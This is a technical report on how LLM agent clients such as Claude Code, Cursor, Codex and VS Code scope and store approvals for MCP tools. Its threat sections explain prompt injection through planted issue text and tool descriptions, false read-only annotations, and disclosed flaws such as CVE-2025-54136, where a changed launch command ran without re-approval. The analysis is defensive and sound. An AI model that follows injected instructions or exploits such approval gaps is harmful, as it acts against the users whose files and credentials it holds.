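# Permission granularity and trust boundaries for tool integrations in LLM agent clients

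## How agent clients connect to tools and ask for permission

An agent client is a program that runs a large language model, connects it to tools and enforces permissions on their use. Examples include Claude Code, VS Code, Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI. Tools are named functions with typed arguments that, for example, read a file, run a command or post a comment in an issue tracker. The model produces only text. When that text contains a tool request, the client either refuses it or carries it out, which is how a model's output can change files, send messages and alter databases.

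Outside developers supply tools to these clients through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets clients discover and call tools offered by separate programs, called MCP servers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. Developers download the protocol's main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the maintainers' announcement of the current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

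No user can inspect all this or answer a question about every action, so clients record approvals. An approval is a decision that lets a server start or a tool call run, once or repeatedly. Permission granularity is the size of the unit an approval covers, which may be a whole server, one tool, or one tool with particular arguments. A coarse approval interrupts the user less but permits more actions. Those extra permissions become important once an attacker has gained influence over a tool, because existing approvals help determine the tool's reach, which is everything it can cause before the user or the client must approve something further.

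### From the prompt to the effect

Suppose a developer copies a project from a public repository, opens it in an agent client and asks the agent to read issue 12 and fix the bug it describes. The project contains a file that names an MCP server for the issue tracker.

Before the prompt arrives, the client assembles its configuration from the user's own settings, from managed settings (those an organisation deploys and users cannot ordinarily override) and from files in the project. A setting's configuration scope is where it comes from and whom it applies to. Project files need the most caution because anyone who can change the project can change them, and this developer has just copied them from a stranger. A client can therefore require permission as early as when it loads the project's configuration. Claude Code does this by asking the user once whether to trust the folder. As of November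 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, documents that in an untrusted folder the client ignores a repository's approvals of its own servers and keeps those servers on a pending list.

Starting the server is a separate permission point. The client contacts a remote server at the network address given in the server's configuration, but it starts a local server by running a launch command from the configuration on the developer's machine. This code runs before the model has received any tool descriptions and before any tool has been called.

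The client then requests the server's list of tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, gives each entry a name, a plain-language description, a schema for the arguments and, optionally, annotations describing the tool's behavior. The client places these definitions in the model's input, and can apply permissions again at this stage by withholding some tools from the model. VS Code separates this decision from the later one about running a call. According to Visual Studio Code's *Use tools with agents*, as of November 2026, enabling a tool makes it available to the agent but does not bypass the approval controls. Similarly, a Claude Code rule that denies an entire tool removes it from the model's context, while a rule that denies only certain uses leaves the tool visible and blocks the matching calls.

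Both the tool list and the order of these steps can vary. A server may change its tools and notify the client. Since the protocol's July 2026 release, the set must not differ between connections, though it may differ with the caller's credentials. That release also removed the opening handshake and the protocol's sessions, so each request now carries its own version and client details, and it let clients cache tool lists. Claude Code (version 2.1.221 or later) has an optional cache that gives the model a remote server's tools from a list saved in an earlier session, and the client connects to the server only when the model first calls one of them.

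The model receives the prompt and the tool definitions and produces a structured request that names the tracker's reading tool and gives the issue number as its argument. Before anything runs, the client checks the request against its rules, then runs it, refuses it or asks the user. Running a call is the last of the four permission points and the only one at which the arguments are known. In VS Code, the user can expand the permission prompt, review the inputs and allow that call once.

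If the answer is yes, the client sends the call to the server, which runs it and returns a result, and the client adds the result to the model's input. The model now has the text of issue 12 and requests other tools to open a source file, then edit it, then run the tests. Each request goes through the same check unless an earlier approval covers it.

A server may also interrupt a call to request a missing detail or a confirmation, which the client collects before it retries the call. In the July announcement, a product head at the database company Supabase welcomed this as a way to confirm a query that would delete data. This protects users from a model's mistakes but not from a dishonest server, because the server controls when it requests confirmation.

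### Why the client has to enforce the rules

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) assigns all these decisions to the application, which it calls the "host". The host enforces security policy, obtains consent and controls connections. The document uses "client" only for a connector inside the host, one for each server, so an agent client such as Claude Code is a host in this sense.

In the previous version of Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". This "must" is not binding, because it is in lower case and the document gives binding force only to words in capitals. The maintainers also concede there that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles. The 2026 page on tools uses a capitalized SHOULD, which only recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. Two clients can therefore both conform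 to the standard and ask for consent at different points, so what a user has permitted depends on the product and its version.

Instructing the model to refuse dangerous actions is not enough to secure an agent, as Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. Every secure system has a trusted computing base, the parts that must work correctly for any of its guarantees to hold. Conventional systems build that base from components that behave the same way every time, such as processor hardware that never executes code from a memory region marked as data. A language model can give different outputs for the same prompt, nobody can prove that it will always apply a policy, and attackers can search for harmless-looking inputs that make it fail. In the paper's illustration, a monitor that correctly denies unauthorised access 99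 per cent of the time fails the other 1 per cent, so an attacker who can try repeatedly will eventually get through.

The remedy is to put a fixed check outside the model. Claude Code's permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", as Anthropic puts it, and instructions in a prompt change what the model attempts without changing what the client allows. In practice the separation is less pure. As of November 2026 Claude Code also has an auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in the user's place, and a classifier can misjudge an unusual input much as a model can. (A rule that explicitly demands a prompt still produces one in that mode.)

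A fixed check must also be able to interpret what it checks. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a policy written in terms of clicks and keystrokes breaks easily, while one written in broad terms may have nothing concrete to enforce. A call to read issue 12 is much easier to judge than one that passes a line of program code to a general-purpose command tool, though both reach the client in the same form.

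### Authentication, authorisation and where the server runs

A user who signs in to a service has not approved everything a model might do with it. Computer security distinguishes authentication, which verifies the identity of whoever makes a request, from authorisation, which grants that party access (Saltzer and Schroeder, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, 1975). Surapani and colleagues apply this distinction to agents, noting that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the delegated authority for a specific request.

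For remote servers, MCP uses OAuth, the standard behind most "sign in and allow access" pages on the web. The user signs in through a browser, an authorisation server issues an access token, and the client attaches that token to every request. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a server returns HTTP error 401 (failed authentication) if the token is invalid or expired. If the token is valid but lacks the necessary permissions, or scopes, the server returns 403 (failed authorisation) and should list the scopes the operation needs. The client can then request a new token that combines the old scopes with the additional ones. The client's permissions therefore tend to accumulate over a session, even if each request adds little.

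This authorisation scheme does not cover local servers that communicate through standard input and output, and it is optional even for remote servers. The maintainers direct local servers of this kind to take credentials from their environment, meaning the values that the operating system or the client passes to the process at launch. These servers need not present a sign-in page or list any scopes, and their access to the rest of the machine depends on operating-system privileges rather than on MCP.

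If there is a token, it determines what the remote service will accept from the client. It doesn't show whether the user wanted a particular call, and only the client can ask the user that. In the example, the developer may have signed in to the tracker with permission to write comments. The tracker will then accept any comment the client sends, including one the developer never intended. The chain can also be longer than this. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes typical deployments that may include several servers and authorisation servers, with databases and internal services behind them.

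### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder also gave the standard statement of least privilege, which says that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The principle limits the damage from an accident or error, and it leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse. They also called for a check on every access and for scepticism towards designs that save time by remembering an earlier check. An approval that a client stores for later use is a remembered check. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that agents make least privilege harder to apply, because a phone app has a settled purpose and its developer can list permissions in advance, whereas an agent's task is set by the user's request and changes with the next one. An agent asked to comment on an issue needs to write in one text box, but if the next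 request is for a summary of the same issue, it only needs to read.

The term "confused deputy" comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, described in *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988). A compiler there had permission to write in its system directory so that it could record usage statistics. It also let users name a file for debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records. The compiler's code was correct for its intended purpose, but it had authority both from its user and from its own permission to write in the system directory, and it had no way to specify which it was using. Hardy's solution was the capability, an object that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it, so that knowing a file's name is not enough to open it.

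An agent client is in the same position as the compiler when it acts with the user's authority on text that somebody else wrote. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection, in which text that a model reads as data causes it to follow an outsider's instructions, as a kind of confused deputy. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, for a flaw in proxy servers that lets a malicious client obtain authorisation codes without proper consent.

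### Three kinds of compromise

A tool is compromised when an attacker influences how it is used, the text it supplies, or its code. The four permission points differ in how much they help against each kind of compromise.

An attacker can misuse a legitimate tool without having access to it, by putting text in a web page, an email or a bug report that the model will read. The model then requests the tool for the attacker's purpose. Vetting the server's publisher or reading its code would not reveal the attack, because nothing is wrong with the server. The evidence is in the call's arguments, such as a recipient or a file name that does not belong to the task, so the client can catch the misuse only by examining them before it runs the call.

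A tool's description or output can contain instructions that steer the model towards tools on other servers. A description can do this as soon as the client shows it to the model, even if the model never calls that tool. By design, no MCP server should be able to read the whole conversation or see into another server, but the model receives descriptions and results from all of them in the same input. A user who carefully approves each call to the server that supplied the instructions may therefore miss a harmful call to a different one. Clients cannot strip out everything that influences the model, because descriptions have to teach it how to use the tools. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to a program that loads new code while it runs. Web browsers make that tolerable by tracking where each script came from and limiting what it can do, but the researchers find that agents have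 no dependable equivalent of either safeguard. The MCP specification takes one limited precaution by requiring clients to treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

Both kinds can occur in one attack. If issue 12 contains planted instructions and the model responds by sending a private file through a mail tool, the attacker has influenced what the tracker returned and how the model used the mail tool, even though the code of both servers is sound.

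Checks on individual calls help least when the server's code is malicious. A local server can act as soon as it starts, without waiting for a call, and the client checks only the requests it sends, not what the server does on its own. Protection therefore depends mostly on the decision to start the server, unless a sandbox, which is an operating system restriction on file and network access, confines it afterwards. A malicious remote server does not run on the user's machine, but it still receives every argument and credential the client sends it, and it can return planted instructions instead of a real result.

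## Approving a whole server, one tool or one call

A client that asks for approval of a tool request must also determine how much that approval covers. When the developer's agent in the earlier example wants to read issue 12, approval could apply to that request alone, to every later use of the reading tool, to everything the tracker's server offers, or to every server on the machine. Clients differ in which of these options they support. The options also depend on how the server's author divides the work into tools.

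### The units, from coarse to fine

The broadest approval covers every tool from every server. In early 2026, this was the only lasting approval for MCP tools in Junie, JetBrains' coding agent. One MCP rule on Junie's list of permitted actions let it run all MCP tools without confirmation, and JetBrains said users could not yet specify particular servers or tools. Other clients offer a similar approval as a mode, such as VS Code's "Allow all" level, which runs every tool call in a session without asking, including calls to built-in tools.

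Approving a server covers all of its tools, so for the tracker it might cover reading, commenting and deleting. Approving one tool covers every use of it. Some clients also let the user approve a group of tools, either by a pattern in their names or by the kind of action. For example, OpenAI says that under the "Allow read actions" permission for connected apps, ChatGPT can read without asking but asks before it makes changes.

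An even narrower approval covers a tool only when it is used with particular arguments, such as a command tool limited to commands that begin with `npm test`. The narrowest approval covers a single call, so an identical request a minute later needs a new approval. Some clients offer little between the extremes. In *Per-chat session approval for MCP tools*, a request on Cursor's forum, Dhaval_Shewale asked for an approval that would last for one chat. The reply, in early 2026, confirmed that users could only approve a single run or approve the tool permanently.

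Approvals at each of these levels cover what may run, and VS Code also has a separate approval for a tool's results. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, current in late 2026, describes one setting that runs a tool without confirmation and another that adds its result to the conversation without review. If the developer chooses only the first for the tracker's reading tool, they still have a chance to notice planted text in issue 12 before the model receives it.

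### Hiding a tool and requiring approval

Codex has separate settings for withholding a tool from the model and for requiring approval to run it. OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol*, the guide to MCP in Codex, describes a list of tools a server may offer, a second list of tools to remove from the first, and an approval mode for those that remain. In its example of a server that controls a browser, the first list contains a tool that opens pages and one that takes screenshots, and the second list removes the screenshot tool. The server's default approval mode is `prompt`, but the page-opening tool is set to `approve`.

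Mistral's coding agent, Vibe Code, makes the same division. According to Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions*, users can enable or disable tools by exact name, wildcard or regular expression, and separately set each tool to "always", "ask" or "never".

The distinction matters when an attacker has written a tool's description, because the description can steer the model only if the client shows it to the model. An approval prompt can't prevent this because it appears after the model has read the description. Neither setting limits what a malicious local server's own process can do.

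### How Claude Code matches its rules

Claude Code checks each tool call against three lists of rules. Deny rules block the call, ask rules prompt the user for approval, and allow rules let it run without asking. As of version 2.1.292, Anthropic documents that the client checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and that the first match determines the outcome. A specific rule has no priority over a general one.

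Suppose the developer allows every tool on the tracker's server, adds an ask rule for the commenting tool, and adds a deny rule for the deleting tool. The agent can then read issues freely, the client asks before each comment, and it refuses every deletion. The opposite arrangement does not work. If the developer denies the whole server and allows the reading tool, the deny rule matches first and the reading tool is unavailable too. An exception can therefore make a broad rule stricter but cannot loosen it. To permit only the reading tool, the developer should allow that tool by name and leave the others without a rule, so that the client asks about them. (File paths are a partial exception, because a deny list can exempt some of the files that an earlier entry in the same list blocks.)

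Other products use a different order. Docker Agent checks deny, then allow, then ask, according to Docker's *Permissions*. With the developer's three rules in that order, comments would go through without a prompt, because the broad allow rule would match before the ask rule. Copying a policy unchanged from one product to the other could therefore remove a safeguard. VS Code can approve a command before checking the user's terminal rules if it considers the command read-only or the command runs in a sandbox. A rule that requires approval for such a command then has no effect.

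Anthropic's documentation for its agent development kit says that deny rules in Claude Code apply even in the mode that skips permission prompts. A user's own checking program cannot override them either. However, Anthropic also supports installable extensions called mods. On a machine with no managed settings and no Team or Enterprise login in use, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule would block.

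Claude Code's rules for MCP tools have the form `mcp__server__tool`. An asterisk stands for any text, so `mcp__github__get_*` covers the tools on a server named `github` whose names begin with `get_`. Deny and ask rules may use the asterisk anywhere, and the deny rule `mcp__*` removes every MCP tool. Claude Code ignores an allow rule unless it spells out the server's name before any asterisk.

Anthropic's stated reason is that the rule then refers to a specific server the user configured. Another reason is that the MCP specification requires tool names to be unique only within a server. Two servers may both offer a tool called `search`, and permission for "`search` on any server" would extend to servers the user has not yet installed. A client cannot rely on the name a server reports for itself, since the specification does not guarantee that this name is unique either. Cursor nevertheless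 accepts a pattern for one tool name on any server and another for all tools on all servers, according to its *permissions.json reference*, which covers version 3.5 and later.

Claude Code also tends to apply ambiguous allow rules narrowly and ambiguous deny rules broadly. If two servers are called `reports` and `reports__v2`, a deny rule that names only `reports` can block tools from both, but an allow rule that names only `reports` cannot approve tools from `reports__v2`. When a file path passes through a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location, an allow rule must match both the requested path and the real location, while a deny rule needs to match only one. As a result, most mistakes in a user's rules lead to an extra prompt or a refused call.

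### Arguments, and why MCP tools are different

Claude Code can base permissions for its built-in tools on the contents of a request. A rule can permit shell commands with a given prefix, edits within one folder, or web requests to one host. Each kind of rule relies on code that interprets the argument. Before the client compares a shell command with the rules, it splits the command at the operators that join commands and requires every part to qualify, so permission to run the tests does not cover a second command chained to them. The client also applies its file-editing rules to any file that a command would write its output to.

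Claude Code supports almost no argument rules for tools from MCP servers. If a settings-file rule for an MCP tool includes anything in parentheses, Claude Code skips the rule and reports it as invalid. The only argument rule it accepts for these tools is a deny rule that the user supplies as a command-line option. This rule blocks calls where one parameter has a given value. It cannot match values inside nested data, combine conditions on two parameters, or match a call that omits the parameter.

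No rule can allow an MCP tool for some arguments and not others. The developer can let the agent post any comment the tracker will accept, or approve comments one by one, but cannot write a rule that permits comments only on issue 12.

Anthropic does not allow parameter matching in allow rules for built-in tools either, reasoning that one acceptable value does not make the whole call safe. For example, a comment on the right issue could still contain a password. Built-in tools instead have rules designed for their main arguments, which Anthropic can write because it knows what each argument does. For an MCP tool, the server's author chooses the parameter names and how the server uses the values. A client that receives the value 12 in a field called `target` cannot determine whether it refers to an issue, a project or a user.

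Even an Anthropic tool loses its finer permissions when it is provided over MCP. In Cowork sessions of the Claude desktop app, the model runs shell commands through an MCP tool instead of the built-in one. Claude Code applies a deny rule for the whole built-in shell tool to the Cowork tool too, but it never applies the allow rules for particular commands.

Users who need finer control can write a hook, a program that Claude Code runs before a tool call and that can deny the call, force a permission prompt or skip it. A hook could permit comments on issue 12 and nothing else, if its author understands the tracker's parameters and keeps up with changes to them. Deny and ask rules that match the call still apply, whatever the hook returns.

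### What other clients offer

VS Code's approval menu groups tools by the server or extension that supplies them. The user can expand a server and select individual tools, or trust all of them with one checkbox. For actions that the client can interpret itself, its Copilot sessions offer narrower approvals, which can cover a command prefix, a web host, or a file or folder. Reading and editing need separate approvals, and approving a host does not approve its subdomains. A user can also make a tool ineligible for automatic approval, which removes that option from the tool's prompt.

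GitLab Duo, GitLab's assistant, requires manual approval of every MCP tool in each session unless the server's configuration entry contains an `approvedTools` field. According to GitLab, setting this field to "true" approves all of the server's current and future tools. Setting it to a list of names approves only those tools. GitLab advises using "true" only for servers the user completely trusts.

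Codex has a default approval mode for each server and an optional override for each tool, so a user can require approval for a server's tools but exempt one that the agent calls constantly. Cursor keeps a single list of the servers and tools that may run without approval. It also has a "Run Everything" mode and an "Auto-review" mode, in which a language model classifies the calls.

| Client and version or date | Approve a whole server | Approve one tool | Other units |
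|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.292 | Rule with the server's name | Rule with the server's and tool's names | Commands, files and web hosts for built-in tools; name patterns within a server |
| VS Code, late 2026 | Checkbox for the server | Checkbox for the tool | Command prefixes, web hosts, files and folders |
| GitLab Duo, extension 6.55.0 or later | One setting, which includes future tools | List of tool names | Single calls |
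| Codex, July 2026 or later | Default mode for the server | Mode that overrides the default | For connected apps, a mode based on read-only labels |
| Cursor 3.5 or later | Server name with a wildcard | Server and tool name | One tool name on any server; command prefixes |
| Junie, early 2026 | Not available | Not available | One rule for all MCP tools |

*Mcp(...) allowlist entries are written but never matched*, a user's report on Cursor's forum, describes entries for individual MCP tools that Cursor saved and then ignored, although entries for shell commands in the same file worked. The report concerns one user's installation. The fault was a safe one, since Cursor asked for approval again each time, but it defeated the purpose of a narrow approval. The user's server for Atlassian, the maker of the issue tracker Jira, offered about 30 tools, and work on a single ticket required several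 of them.

### When the server's design defeats the unit

A client can offer separate permissions only for things the server presents separately. If the tracker's author provides separate tools for reading, commenting on and deleting issues, the developer can treat them differently in any client with per-tool approvals. The author could instead provide a single `manage_issue` tool that does all three, depending on an `action` parameter. An approval meant to let the agent read without interruption would then also let it delete.

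In Claude Code, the developer could block calls to that tool whose action is "delete", but only with the command-line rule described above, and only if the author made the action a top-level parameter. If the server treated a missing action as a deletion, the rule would not block that call. With most of the per-tool settings in the table, the developer must either approve everything such a tool does or answer a prompt for each call.

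The problem is greatest when one tool accepts commands in a whole language, such as SQL. The MCP specification includes an example tool called `execute_sql`, which takes a region and a database query as arguments. The query is a string, so the same tool can count the rows in a table or erase the table, and its definition doesn't distinguish the two. If it is the server's only tool, approving it is the same as approving the server.

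Clients have this difficulty with their own command tools. Microsoft explains that the agent in VS Code uses one tool to run any terminal command, so the client evaluates each command to avoid giving that tool unrestricted approval. By default, common read-only commands run automatically and commands that delete files need approval. Claude Code has a similar built-in set of read-only commands. It asks for approval when it cannot fully parse a command, and always does so for commands longer than 10,000 characters.

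These checks divide a broad tool into smaller units, but imperfectly. Microsoft acknowledges that VS Code may miss parts of a compound command, that it parses some shells with a grammar written for another, and that obfuscated commands can evade the rules. Microsoft calls automatic terminal approval a "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", and Cursor describes its own lists in nearly the same words. Anthropic warns that a deny rule for a shell command covers the form the model usually writes and may not match the same program started in another way.

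None of these clients documents even an imperfect parser for queries sent to an outside developer's database tool. The server's author is better placed to help, and can offer one tool that can only read and another that can write, with the database enforcing the difference. Otherwise, the user must either approve all queries or judge each one.

A server can also add tools after the user has answered, and whether the earlier approval covers them depends on how the user expressed it. GitLab's "true" setting covers new tools by definition, and a Claude Code rule with a wildcard for the whole server covers them because it matches any tool name the server presents. A pattern such as `get_*` covers a new tool if its name fits, but the server's author chooses the name, and a tool called `get_report` could do more than read.

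When a client approves tools from a list of exact names, a new tool has no approval until the user adds it. Codex's list of enabled tools is stricter because it also hides unlisted tools from the model. A list of disabled tools does not block tools created after the user wrote it. Microsoft's description of the server checkbox in VS Code is unclear about whether approval covers tools added later. Exact names do not help when an existing tool keeps its name but changes what it does. Whether the approval still applies then depends on what the client attached it to.

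### How far clients can rely on "read-only" labels

Labels from the server could make this sorting easier, because the user could approve all the harmless tools without naming each one. MCP has had four optional labels of this kind, a form of tool annotation, since March 2025. They indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes may be destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with an open-ended set of outside parties. The defaults are deliberately cautious, so a client should assume that an unlabelled tool writes, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside parties (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

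Codex bases permissions on these labels. *The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an approval mode that OpenAI added in version 0.144.0, in July. The client runs a tool without a prompt only if it carries the read-only label and not the destructive one. It asks for approval if the tool is labeled destructive, and treats everything else as a write, which also needs approval. The mode also removes the options to approve a tool for the session or permanently, so each write needs its own approval. OpenAI's sample configuration lists this mode for connected apps such as Google Drive, along with a switch that blocks an app's destructive tools.

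The mode suits a server whose author has labelled the tools honestly. An honest author could not label `manage_issue` read-only, so the client would prompt the user for every use, including harmless ones. If the server had separate tools with accurate labels, the client would prompt only for comments and deletions. Vaughan notes that many community servers still had no annotations in July 2026. In this mode, a missing label causes extra prompts but does not let a write through without approval.

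OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that a tool with a destructive label always needs approval, even if it also has a read-only label. This rule treats contradictory labels cautiously, but it doesn't protect against false ones. A malicious author can label a tool that deletes data as read-only, omit the destructive label, and pass the check.

The specification in force since July 2026 therefore limits trust to annotations from trusted servers. The documentation for the protocol's C# software kit, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, states more directly that clients should "never make tool use decisions" based on annotations from untrusted servers. By that standard, somebody must decide to trust the server before a client may skip a prompt because a tool is labelled read-only.

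According to the March post, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review of the labels how a client could use information it could not trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers entirely. The resulting compromise calls every label a hint and lets each client decide how much weight to give it. A company that runs its own servers can reasonably base policy on their labels, while the labels on an unknown server are "informational at best". The maintainers add that most clients do not make this distinction in practice and treat installing a server as sufficient evidence of trust. Such clients therefore accept the labels of any server the user installs.

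An accurate read-only label means only that the tool does not modify its environment. The tracker's reading tool is still read-only when it returns an issue full of planted instructions, and so is a tool that reads a private file for the model to send elsewhere. As the maintainers point out, the risk of a tool that searches email depends on which other tools the agent has in the same session.

Work on better labels continues, with five open proposals for new annotations or related features according to the March post, and six according to a later charter for the Model Context Protocol's interest group on the subject. The group is considering whether a label could apply to a tool's result, and whether a server could supply labels at the time of a call instead of fixing them in the tool's definition. Labels for individual calls would help with a tool like `manage_issue`, because the server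 could mark one request as a read and the next as a deletion. But the client would still have to trust the server's labels. The maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox for any rule that must hold even if the labels are false, such as a ban on sending data out.

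## What an approval is attached to and how long it lasts

A stored approval's duration may be one call, one session or unlimited. Its identity is what the client compares to decide whether a new request concerns the thing the user approved, such as a server's name, a folder's path, a launch command, a tool's definition or a file's contents.

LangChain's coding agent uses one dialog to set both what an approval applies to and how long it lasts. The dialog covers a project's hooks, which clients can run during tool calls and at other points, such as the start of a session. According to LangChain's documentation, the user can approve the hook file's current contents for the current session, approve the workspace persistently, or refuse. The persistent approval is also looser, because it applies to a workspace whose files may change.

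### How long approvals last

In Claude Code, how long an approval lasts depends on the action. If a user approves a shell command or a web domain and chooses not to be asked again, the client saves a permanent rule for the whole git repository, according to Anthropic's documentation. An approval to modify files lasts only until the session ends. When the prompt cannot show everything that a lasting approval would allow, the client offers only a one-time approval. For a chain of commands, it saves up to five rules, one for each part that needed approval, so those parts can later run in other combinations without a prompt.

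An approval can also end earlier than the user expects. Anthropic says that since 6 November 2026, a Claude Code cloud session that moves to a new machine drops its session-long allow rules if it cannot carry over all its deny and ask rules. When LangChain's agent runs with no user present, it ignores trust remembered from interactive sessions and requires an explicit opt-in for a repository's hooks. Some experimental systems revoke a grant when the task ends, but these products tie duration to calls, sessions and stored settings.

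Ending an approval in the client doesn't necessarily end the access it granted. When a user removes a remote MCP server, Claude Code deletes its stored access tokens for that server but does not revoke them at the authorisation server, so a copy of a token elsewhere could keep working until it expires. A logout command revokes the tokens where the authorisation server supports this, but the user has to run it before removing the MCP server.

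### How an approval outlives the thing approved

Suppose the developer's project defines a server named `tracker`, whose command starts version 1 of the tracker program. The developer looks at the command and approves the server permanently. A month later, a colleague makes a legitimate edit to the entry so that `tracker` starts version 2, which can also export issues to a spreadsheet. If the client recorded only the name `tracker` as approved, version 2 starts without a prompt, even though the developer has never considered whether to allow exports.

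A client that recorded the launch command would notice the edit. It would not notice if the original command had simply started the newest version available, because the text of that command stays the same from one release to the next. What the client catches therefore depends on what it compares:

| What the client compares | Same name, new launch command | Same command, new program code | Only a tool's description changes |
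|---|---|---|---|
| Server's name | Approval still holds | Approval still holds | Approval still holds |
| Folder's path | Approval still holds | Approval still holds | Approval still holds |
| Launch command | Client asks again | Approval still holds | Approval still holds |
| Tool definitions | Client asks again only if the definitions differ | Client asks again only if the definitions differ | Client asks again |
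| Command and program files | Client asks again | Client asks again | Approval still holds if the text comes from outside those files |

The last row is not available for a remote server, because the client never has the program's files. The server's operator can replace the code at any time, and the client can observe only the address, the tool definitions and the results.

Programmers call the general fault "time of check to time of use". A program checks something once and relies on the result later, after the thing checked may have changed.

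### Trust stored by path

Clients commonly attach folder trust to the folder's path. IBM's *Workspace trust*, which documents its coding agent Bob, describes a dialog that appears the first time a user opens a folder. Bob saves the answer in a file in the user's home directory and does not show the dialog for that folder again. The user can also trust the parent folder, which covers everything inside it. If the user copies a project there a year later, Bob trusts it automatically, even if the project did not exist when the user answered.

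The client also has to work out which path a project belongs to, and may rely partly on information from the project itself. In a commentary on a flaw in Claude Code, Crosley explains how a repository could supply false information about its location and so match a path the user had already trusted. Trusting a parent folder increases the risk because the false information could match that folder's path too. The general remedy is to identify a project only from facts that its files cannot alter.

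The same reasoning applies to where a client keeps its approvals. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code stores each project's trust status in the user's own configuration file, outside the project. But it also reads approvals of project servers from a local settings file inside the project, which a stranger's repository could include. Claude Code therefore applies those approvals only if git is not tracking the file, and it checks this only after the user has trusted the folder. Before version 2.1.207, it applied approvals from an untracked file even if the user had never trusted the folder.

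LangChain's agent re-evaluates trust each time a session's working directory changes, so trust in the folder where the session began doesn't extend to the next one. Anthropic made a narrower change to Claude Code in November 2026. If a user adds a second directory to a session, that directory can register plugin sources only after the user accepts a separate trust dialog for it.

### Cursor and CVE-2025-54136

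In *CVE-2025-54136*, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) of the security group Check Point Research describe a hostile version of the tracker example. (A CVE number identifies a flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.) They found that Cursor asked for approval when it first encountered an MCP server in a project, and afterwards identified that server only by its name.

Someone with write access to a shared repository could therefore add a harmless server, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then change its launch command. Cursor would run the new command without a prompt each time the colleague opened the project. The researchers used this to take control of a test machine with the privileges of the user who had opened the project. The need for write access and one earlier approval limits who could do this, but any team member's stolen account would be enough.

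Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July without mentioning the flaw in the release notes. When Charikov and colleagues tested the new version, any change to a server's configuration, even an added space, triggered a prompt and took effect only after the user accepted it.

The fix tied each approval to the whole configuration entry instead of just the name. The comparison is stricter than necessary, because it counts even an extra space as a change when a space does not affect what runs, but Cursor does not have to judge which edits matter. The comparison does not cover the program that the command starts, so if a colleague edits a script without changing the configuration, it will not detect the edit.

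### Folder trust in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI

In February 2026, the security company Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reported the same kind of fault in three more clients, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. After a user had trusted a project folder, a later commit could change the project's MCP configuration. When the user next fetched the latest code and opened the agent, the client loaded the new configuration and ran the new command without asking again.

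In Claude Code, as in Cursor, an approved server could keep its name while its command changed. Mindgard also found nine other routes through files that Claude Code loads automatically, some of which ran commands while others exposed data or inserted instructions for the model. In Codex, project configuration could also affect the sandbox mode and approval policy, so a change could weaken later checks as well as start a program. Gemini CLI listed a project's MCP servers in its first trust dialog, so the user could assess them, but it gave no such warning about later changes.

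All three vendors declined to treat this as a vulnerability. Anthropic closed the report as informative, OpenAI as informational at its lowest priority, and Google as intended behavior. They did not dispute what the clients did. As Mindgard reports their replies, the case for leaving the design alone has three premises:

- **Trust covers continuing contents.** A user who trusts a workspace trusts what the repository contains now and what it will contain later. All three vendors relied on some form of this premise.
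- **Code review is the check on later changes.** Anthropic expects developers to rely on pull requests and review, as they do for the rest of their code.
- **Repeated prompts tire users.** OpenAI argued that asking after every change would lead people to approve without reading. If several developer tools each added such prompts, users would also face overlapping requests about the same edit.

Mindgard disputes the premise about continuing contents, arguing that the dialog does not tell users they are accepting every future commit. The people who can make those commits also change. Trust the user gave in January extends to a contractor who joins in July and to anyone who steals a contributor's credentials. The user cannot limit trust to particular authors or dates. This is a strong objection to the dialog's wording, though Mindgard offers no evidence of how users understand it. A vendor could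 meet the objection by stating the scope plainly, without changing the behavior.

Mindgard replies that a reviewer can easily miss a one-word change to a launch command in a pull request that touches forty files, particularly if the reviewer doesn't know that the field starts a program. Developers also often open a colleague's branch to review it, and the folder's path is the same whichever branch it contains. The client may then run the new configuration before anyone has finished reviewing it.

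On prompt fatigue, Mindgard expects most users to see no prompts in an ordinary week, because teams rarely edit these files once a project works. It gives no counts of these edits, and how quickly repeated prompts wear down attention is a separate empirical question. The prediction is plausible if the client checks only configuration that can start programs, but it would fail if the client checked every file in the project, since those change daily. Mindgard also cited Cursor and VS Code as products that already asked for approval again after a change, although VS Code has since moved to folder trust for project servers.

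A better argument for the vendors than the one about fatigue is that anyone who can commit a change to the MCP configuration can usually also change the project's tests or build scripts, which the developer or the agent will soon run. A new prompt when the configuration changes leaves that route open. The prompt still has some value, because a configured server can start as soon as the project opens, while a test command normally passes through the client's permission rules and perhaps a sandbox. How much the prompt helps therefore depends on how well the client controls the other ways project code can run.

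### What has changed since the reports

Codex has changed the most. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes three changes. Version 0.122.0 stopped untrusted projects from loading their own hooks. Version 0.129.0 began recording a hash of each command hook's definition and skipping the hook until the user had reviewed it. Version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at startup.

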